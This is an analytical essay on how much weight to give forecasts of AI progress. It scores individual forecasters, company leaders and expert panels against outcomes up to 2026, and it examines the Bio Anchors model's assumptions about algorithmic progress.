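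Matthews's main lesson is to trust the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". In practice the change is fairly modest. In 2015 he would have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright, and now his default response is extreme scepticism. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, so he isn't a neutral judge.

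### The scored records

Other people point to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, but Matthews relies mostly on Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the same community. Both took part in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024, in which 421 people answered eleven questions about AI in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth. The respondents as a group also did well on several questions:

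| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
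| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so later respondents started from much higher scores. Cotra registered her answers about a week before the announcement.

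In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged that she had been somewhat too bullish about test scores, overestimating nearly all of them except FrontierMath. She says she "completely bombed" on revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Part of that miss may come from the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion for revenue at the end of 2024. A friend of hers put it at about $6.4 billion, and the growth rate she expected would then have given about $24 billion.

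Half the survey's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI found that they scored about the same as those who expected this later, so the survey does not show that people who expect AI to transform the world soon are better forecasters. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

In January 2026 Cotra made ten more predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas (games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics), she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one she gave about 20%. She scored the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

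AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. One model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and several systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. AI had probably managed a third easier task, making a simple visual novel. It seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video, and Cotra could not tell whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party. Two of the harder tasks, planning a wedding for 100 guests and matching a top player at a complicated new card game, were still far off. It was unclear whether AI could manage the other harder task, writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a paper. Cotra decided that AI had beaten this prediction in spirit.

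She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her revenue forecast also looked low again. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $105 billion in August.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, made much bolder claims in *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027. He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and the US government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He was extrapolating from the computing power used to train leading models, which was growing about threefold a year, and from better algorithms, which he thought added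 a similar gain. Together, these make roughly a tenfold increase every year.

At least two people have graded the essay in detail. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's main claims against the evidence in March 2026, then had a rival model look for errors in that check. Infrastructure investment and algorithmic efficiency were running ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, and test scores broadly matched them. According to Matthews, Aschenbrenner predicted $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026, and actual investment was on track for $650–700 billion. But AI had not become the "drop-in coworker" he described. He also didn't foresee that Chinese companies would innovate independently or that freely downloadable models would thrive.

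Aschenbrenner expected revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Harris counted this as a shortfall because the best figure then available was $60 billion. According to You and Bye's later figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion within weeks of that date. If the forecast was about a single company, revenue fell well short, with Anthropic at $65 billion.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sorted Aschenbrenner's claims by subject and found that most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on course. Aschenbrenner had described models that spend far longer thinking about a problem, and OpenAI released its first such model four months later. He had also expected electricity to limit data centre construction more than chips would. His political forecasts did much worse. By May 2026 the leading companies had not merged into a national project and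 Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Export controls on chips, which he expected to tighten, had loosened. Some of the political deadlines run to 2028, so those forecasts could still come true.

### Luck and selection

The main objection to trusting these people is that their admirers picked them out after seeing the results. If 1,000 people each make one bold claim with a 2% chance of coming true, about 20 will be right by luck, and the public will hear interviews with those 20 and soon forget the rest.

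Suppose that ten of the 1,000 are better forecasters than the rest, and that their bold claims come true 20% of the time. They will produce about two hits, and the other 990 people will produce about 20. Someone known only for one hit therefore has about a 9% chance of being one of the ten.

A longer record can separate skill from luck much better. Suppose everybody makes five independent claims, each with a 20% chance of coming true. The chance of getting all five right by luck is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so about 0.3 of the 1,000 people would do it on average. If the gifted ten are right 60% of the time on such claims, about 0.8 of them would get all five right on average. A person who gets all five right is then about 71% likely to be one of the ten.

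That calculation fails if the person also made claims that nobody counted. Someone who makes 25 claims at 20% each should expect to get five right by luck. It also fails if the claims all depend on the same thing. If all five come true whenever AI progress is fast and none do when it is slow, they are effectively one claim, and about 200 of the 1,000 people will get them all right. The forecaster also has to state the claims in advance, clearly enough to leave little room for argument later. Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper was fairly specific, but people still disagreed about whether it had come true.

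The careers that impressed Matthews don't pass this test. Several people he met in 2015 went on to do influential work on AI, such as Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They had staked years of their lives on AI mattering, but Matthews doesn't report any dated predictions from them. He also admits that he doesn't remember everyone he met, and the ones who became important are the easiest to remember. Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, may have remembered Kurzweil's successes more easily too. He wrote in a comment on Aaronson's post that many of Kurzweil's predictions had proven accurate, but Luu went through a list and found that only 7% had.

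The evidence for Cotra and Wildeford's skill is stronger, because they answered fixed questions in advance and the organisers counted every miss. But Matthews named them after the results were in, so the odds depend on how many other forecasters he might have named instead. If ten forecasters he already respected took part, the chance that at least two would finish in the top 14 of 421 by luck is about 4%, and with twenty it is about 14%. If he had named just these two beforehand, the chance of both finishing that high by luck would have been about one in a thousand. The eleven questions also overlap, since Epoch AI thinks one underlying improvement in ability may drive most of the test scores. The survey is decent evidence of skill at forecasting AI one year ahead, though a second year of results would add a lot.

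If the probabilities Cotra gave her ten predictions for 2026 were right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December. That result would give her a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for someone who gave every prediction a 50% chance. The August scores are consistent with that result, but the sample is small and she did the grading herself.

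Aschenbrenner wrote his claims down two years ahead and other people graded them, but his successes are not independent. Heavy investment, scarce electricity and rising test scores all follow if the AI boom continues, so predicting them correctly is closer to one success than to three. His claims about governments depended most on something besides the boom, and most of those have failed so far. Dubach adds that anyone who read specialist analysis of the chip industry could have worked out most of the technical forecasts, though he still credits Aschenbrenner with real foresight. Some of the credit in the likelihood ratio therefore belongs to the analysts Aschenbrenner read.

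A fair test of the whole community would include its less successful members. The forecasts for 2025 collected in *2025 in AI predictions* mostly overestimated AI, although the collection probably over-represents optimists. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, expected AI capable of causing a very serious incident that year, and the compiler judged this likely false. Another forecaster predicted a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model got 37.2%. The State of AI Report, unlike most forecasters, publishes all its misses, and its success rate is 57% even if each partly correct forecast counts as half.

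These records justify giving Cotra's next one-year forecast of AI progress a likelihood ratio well above 1. They are much weaker grounds for trusting a forecast of 30% economic growth, because none of the scored questions was about growth.

### Forecasters who gain from being believed

De Forest was right about radio, but he was also selling shares. Company leaders who predict rapid AI progress also have a financial interest in being believed. When Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion. Much of that value depends on what investors think AI will do next.

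The best-documented case is a forecast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in March 2025 at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Fortune (2025) quoted him as adding that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the ...". The first deadline was September 2025 and the second was March 2026.

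Amodei didn't make clear whose code he meant. Fortune took him to mean all code everywhere, and on that reading he was plainly wrong. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, read him more charitably, as meaning Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the prediction, several articles reported him as saying that AI now wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, but Redwood did not believe the figure was true even there. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks the forecast false, because it considers lines of code the wrong thing to count.

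The dispute got more confused in 2026. In January, the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune article that month (2026) called Amodei's prediction largely true of Anthropic but said that AI wrote only 20% to 40% of the code in most other businesses. It also misstated his deadline as six to nine months, which made him look more accurate. In June, the blog post *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* (Rentier Digital) put Anthropic's figure at 80% of merged code and declared that the prediction had come true, although Amodei had said 90%.

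Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. If the June and September figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% between 15 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. He was right about the direction and about his own company, but the change took at least two and a half times as long as the six months he allowed.

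In an interview on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the whole period covered by his forecast about code.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made vaguer claims and moved the date. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Because he keeps renewing the forecast, it carries little weight, even if he is eventually right.

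Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AGI will probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. His forecast will be hard to score because the deadline is far away and people disagree about what AGI means. Amodei's forecast was the most useful of the three because he gave a number and a short deadline, so people could tell that what he predicted was late. These three forecasts may make company leaders look like worse forecasters than they are. When the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, he found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

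People who run AI companies know things that outsiders don't, so their forecasts shouldn't be ignored altogether. Amodei, for example, can see unreleased models and how his engineers work. Suppose an impartial insider would predict some breakthrough 50% of the time if it were coming and 5% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the prediction should raise an estimate from 2% to about 17%. A chief executive with shares to sell might know just as much, but make the same prediction 80% of the time if the breakthrough were coming and 40% of the time if it were not. The ratio is then only 2, and the estimate should rise from 2% to about 4%.

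A reader can recover more of that knowledge by separating what the speaker can see from what he can't. Amodei could see Anthropic's code but had no special knowledge of how fast banks or hospitals would adopt AI, and his prediction was much more accurate inside Anthropic than outside it. A reader can also look for statements that could hurt the speaker if they were false. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a securities filing, so the September figure deserves more trust than a remark at a conference.

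When forecasters stand to lose something by making a forecast, that is better evidence of their sincerity than of their accuracy. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 on his company's AGI and was still wrong. Aschenbrenner has backed his forecasts with an investment firm. It loses money if he is wrong, but he also gains if he persuades other investors to buy what he owns. Even alarming statements can serve a company's interest. The post on Rentier Digital argues that Anthropic's warning about AI building itself, published three days after the company filed to go public, was part of its strategy. The timing alone doesn't show that, but it is a reason not to assume that every warning from a company goes against its own interest.

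At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which puts the later deadline in January 2027. Judging by the 90% forecast, a listener should expect this to happen later than he said, and much sooner at companies like Anthropic than elsewhere.

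## The case for trusting panels of forecasters

Amodei is one person, and he gains if people believe him. When he says that AI may soon do all of software engineering, a cautious listener might prefer to ask what a few hundred informed people think. If their combined estimate is a 3% chance, the listener would stay close to that, however confident Amodei sounds. Panels also avoid the problem of picking admired individuals in hindsight, because the organisers choose the members before anybody knows who will turn out to be right.

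### What averaging removes

Suppose three people guess a number whose true value is 50, and they say 30, 55 and 80. They miss by 18 on average, but the average of their guesses is 55, which misses by only 5. Their errors mostly cancel because some guesses are too low and others too high. If they say 20, 30 and 40 instead, they miss by 20 on average, and so does the average of their guesses, 30. Averaging doesn't help in that case because all three guesses are too low.

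Most panels fall somewhere between these cases. If all the forecasters are about equally good, then

typical error of the average = typical error of one forecaster × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. With 100 forecasters and unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the average has a tenth of one person's typical error. With ρ = 0.3 it still has 55%, and raising the number to 10,000 barely helps.

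People who forecast AI read the same news and extend the same published trends, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. A questionnaire can also mislead all of them at once. AI Digest's survey for 2025 gave a starting figure for revenue that was partly four months out of date. Anyone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14 billion from that figure, and Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have led them to $19 billion. Averaging the 421 answers could not correct this $5 billion error, because the respondents were all given the same figure.

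### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), they worked through four stages, arguing in teams and revising their own forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

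Some of the tournament's questions ran to 2100, too late to reward forecasters for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it can't penalise a mistake that everybody makes.

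By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests, and each group had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
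| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. If the four results were independent, the experts gave the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But faster progress in language models probably caused all four, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

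Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts almost equally accurate. This may be partly because the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

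Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. Individually, though, they could not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Combining the forecasts therefore mattered much more than who made them. Even so, the combined forecast did no better than extending the trend.

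The discussions may have led forecasters to make some of the same errors. During the tournament, the spread in the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. Agreement after discussion can mean that people have pooled what they know, or that they have talked each other into the same mistake. The specialists' figure is based on dates from only nine people.

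### Asking the researchers

Surveys lack the prizes and the team discussions, but they reach far more specialists. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences: 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Each survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the first survey, by about 2060 in the second and by 2047 in the third. By December 2024 the date had moved to 2042, as Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

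*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between the two, so respondents had real news to react to. But the date has now moved earlier three times, and anyone who expects the next survey to move it earlier again should already hold an earlier date than the latest survey gives.

A sceptic could reply that 2042 was 18 years away when the researchers answered, within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found in predictions since the 1950s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the researchers have learned something or returned to the earlier pattern. But in 2016 they gave a date 45 years away, so they haven't always predicted the same wait.

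The wording of the question is a more serious problem. The surveyed researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the answer was 2138, 77 years later than the answer for every *task*, though the two questions sound nearly the same. In 2024 it was 2098, 56 years later. Most of these researchers work on narrower problems and may never have thought hard about either question. If rewording the question moves the answer by half a century, a twenty-year disagreement with that answer is little reason to reject a startling forecast.

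The latest AI Impacts survey may also be missing the people who know most about the newest models. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it collected the addresses.

The 2024 survey was most strikingly wrong about mathematics. The median researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Within two years AI had solved two of them. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*), and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

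### LEAP and Todd's scores

Surveys run every few years go out of date quickly, so the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month or so since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who include highly cited scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

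Experts mostly expected faster progress than the public did. Superforecasters agreed with the experts on most questions and expected slightly less progress where they differed. All three groups expected much slower progress than company leaders did, who predicted human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many of these forecasts with what had happened by October. The table combines his figures with the panel's own:

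| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or helps greatly to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 (median expert) | Solved in 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
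| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A listener who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

Todd published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. Several of his forecasts were still too low. He expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above what most of the panel expected, but models reached 53% a year early. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon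 looked about right. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

The figure for work shows how a panel can get a level wrong because it was given an inaccurate baseline. LEAP's organisers told respondents that AI assisted with 2% of American work hours in November 2024, but a later version of the same research raised the estimate to around 4.1%. People who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 thought they were predicting a doubling, when they were actually predicting no growth. Growth from 4.1% to 5.7% is less than a doubling, so they probably overestimated the speed of change even though their number was too low.

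A median also doesn't show how many panel members agree with the startling claim. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers to the Millennium Prize question from 277 experts. A quarter put the chance at more than 81%, and another quarter at less than 30%. A confident prediction of a solution by 2040 would have sounded bold next to the median, even though dozens of the panel's experts agreed with it. Across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and each expert's uncertainty accounted for the rest.

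Readers also need to check what a panel's number refers to. Many people took LEAP's first report to mean that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had instead asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would judge progress in 2030. The organisers reworded their account after readers objected in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

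### Are slow forecasts just easier to catch?

Some of this apparent slowness could come from when the forecasts are scored. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 milestones an even chance of arriving within five years, about 50 will arrive in time. After two years, 15 might already have arrived, well ahead of their median dates, but none can count as late because no deadline has passed. Scoring the panel at that point would make it look too slow 15 times and never too fast, even though its forecasts were sound.

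This happened to the researchers' 2022 survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander went through its 32 milestones in June 2023 and found that nine had come early. None could have been late by then, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. The nine weren't really separate surprises either, since three had happened before the survey went out and ChatGPT accounted for another five.

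The researchers had still underestimated the pace of progress. Eight of the nine milestones arrived so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. A calibrated panel should expect only about three of the 32 milestones ever to arrive that early. Some respondents also hadn't kept up with their field. Although an AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, the median answer in 2022 was that this would happen in 2027.

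The 2016 survey looks much better, partly because enough time had passed for errors in both directions to show. Eleven of its milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier, and by Alexander's grading five had arrived, close to the expected half. Alexander suspects luck, because the researchers seem to place medium-hard tasks several years away whenever anyone asks. From 2016 to 2022, their typical date for a milestone moved later by three years. It would have moved by six if they had simply given the same number of years each time, and without new evidence it would not have moved at all if they had kept to their original dates.

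The same bias affects Todd's scores, but unevenly. The FrontierMath forecast for 2030 could only have failed by being too low, since a forecast that was too high would still have had four years to come true. Forecasts for the end of 2026 had just two months left, so their bias is small, and forecasts for the end of 2025 no longer have it. The company leaders probably benefit most, because it's too early to count their predictions of human-level AI by 2027 or 2029 as too optimistic, while everybody else's low numbers already count as too pessimistic.

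The fairest check is to fix one date for every question and score them all together. The AI Digest survey did this for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found its forecasts mostly close. Forecasters were clearly too low on three of the seven quantities, too high on two, and almost exact on two, including FrontierMath. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three happened. The Brier score for those forecasts is about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, though three questions is a small sample.

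The slowness is therefore real, but it was modest over one year. The respondents to that survey were also atypical. Most were early in their careers, had come through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and were unusually bullish about AI. If even their forecasts were slightly low, a more ordinary panel's would probably have been lower.

### Why the panels were slow

Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. One was that he often put his forecasts halfway between AI's older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, but it did. Some teams in the 2022 tournament had explicitly defended the older trend, objecting that colleagues who pointed to recent progress were paying too little attention to the longer view. Taking the longer view is good advice for most subjects, but it works badly just after the pace has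 changed.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons suggest that the habit persisted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. A doubling every four months would have brought it to 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. One new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

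His other mistake was to assume that equal increases in percentage points are equally hard. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so somebody who expects 12% to follow 10% will be far too low. Scores can't keep multiplying like this as they approach 100%, so it works better to multiply the odds. FrontierMath scores went from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 34. Multiplying the odds by 34 again gives 96% by the end of 2026, while adding the same number of points again gives only 79%. The actual score was 94% by September. A line through two points can fit the next one by luck, but the example shows that a test can look far from finished a year before models nearly complete it.

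The other difficulty is how far forecasters' skill extends, both in time and across subjects. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. That lead is impressive, but the questions lasted less than a year and were mostly about world events. Hadshar found little evidence that the lead carries over to technical subjects or distant dates.

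The tournament's long-range forecasts are not very consistent with each other. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance to a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the probability can't fall with a later deadline. About 26% of them thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise by 2072. Although these forecasters are careful with numbers, they hadn't settled their views on these questions.

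### How far a panel's low number should count

Suppose a panel of superforecasters gives a 2% chance to a startling claim about what AI will be able to do in three years. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' odds on the four AI results were about three to four times the superforecasters' odds. Multiplying the panel's odds by 3.5 raises 2% to about 7%, and this correction seems cautious because even the experts' odds were too low. The factor of 3.5 comes from only four related questions in one period of unusually fast progress, so a reader might use a smaller factor for a panel that has since learned to expect faster progress.

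For a test score or another quantity that will be measured within a year, a recent panel deserves more trust than a lone forecaster, provided that its members started from up-to-date figures. If 400 people expect 60% and one person predicts 95%, the result will probably be nearer to 60%, though results land above the panel's figure more often than below it. A panel's forecast may be out of date after only six months. AI forecasters could help, because developers can rerun them whenever there is news. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that AI forecasters had caught up with superforecasters on its regularly updated questions. AI forecasters that use the same few models may make highly correlated mistakes, though some developers combine models from different companies.

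For dates decades away, a panel's low probability is weak evidence against a claim that something will come much sooner. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. A few months later Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with excellent records, gave AGI a 31% chance by the same year. Differing definitions explain some of the gap, but a reader who deferred to forecasters could have started from either number. LEAP's more recent median date for AGI, 2050, applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thinks that 80% likely, so the forecast implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, rather than 50%.

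Panels' caution has been more accurate on some subjects than on others. The tournament's forecasters expected too much of climate technology, and even the bullish respondents to AI Digest's survey overestimated public concern about AI. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. A panel's 2% estimate for a sudden jump in national income next year should therefore count for much more than its 2% estimate for a new result in mathematics. Revenue is the exception, because panels have repeatedly underestimated it even though it depends on customers as well as technology.

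How much a startling forecast should change an estimate based on a panel's answer also depends on whether the panel had already considered that forecast. Suppose the panel's answer of 2% has been corrected to 7%, and the forecast has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the panel answered before the forecast came out, combining the two gives about 26%. If its members had read and weighed the forecast and still said 2%, their answer already includes that evidence, and the estimate should stay near 7% unless there is reason to think they misjudged it.

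## The case for judging the reasoning behind the date

A reader can't check a panel's median of 2% from the number alone. If the members assumed that spending on AI would level off, and it then triples, the reader can't tell whether to move to 3% or to 30%. People who judge the reasoning therefore identify the inputs that produced a forecast's date and test each one.

The reasoning in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, is easier to judge than that of most AI forecasts because she published her inputs and arithmetic. She estimated that transformative AI would arrive around 2050. That now looks about twenty years too late, and other people have been able to find out why by checking her work.

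### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Cotra defined transformative AI as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that computing power was the main obstacle. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, this split the problem into two questions: how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

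Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She made six guesses, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

| Anchor | Training would take about as much computation as | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
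| Genome | a brain-speed model needs with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were much too low. "Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the report.

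She had trends to work with for the second question. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and the cost to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years.

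Combining the two answers gave an 8% chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

### The input that was wrong

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much one input matters. It uses *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. If new algorithms reach the same ability with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips.

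The leading model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, is about 300 billion times higher. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year, and prices that halve every two and a half years add a factor of 1.32. Algorithmic progress of 30% a year, which is about what Cotra assumed, adds 1.3. Multiplied together, these make effective compute grow 2.4-fold a year, so

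years needed = log(300 billion) / log(2.4) ≈ 30

and the date is 2050. If algorithms improve by 200% a year instead, the last factor is 3, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year, and the wait falls to 15 years. The date is then 2035. This sketch leaves out both the jump in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she set on later growth, so its close match with her median is partly luck.

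In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander blames the forecast's late date mainly on its assumption about algorithmic progress. Measured progress in algorithms has been roughly 200% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, all implying that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

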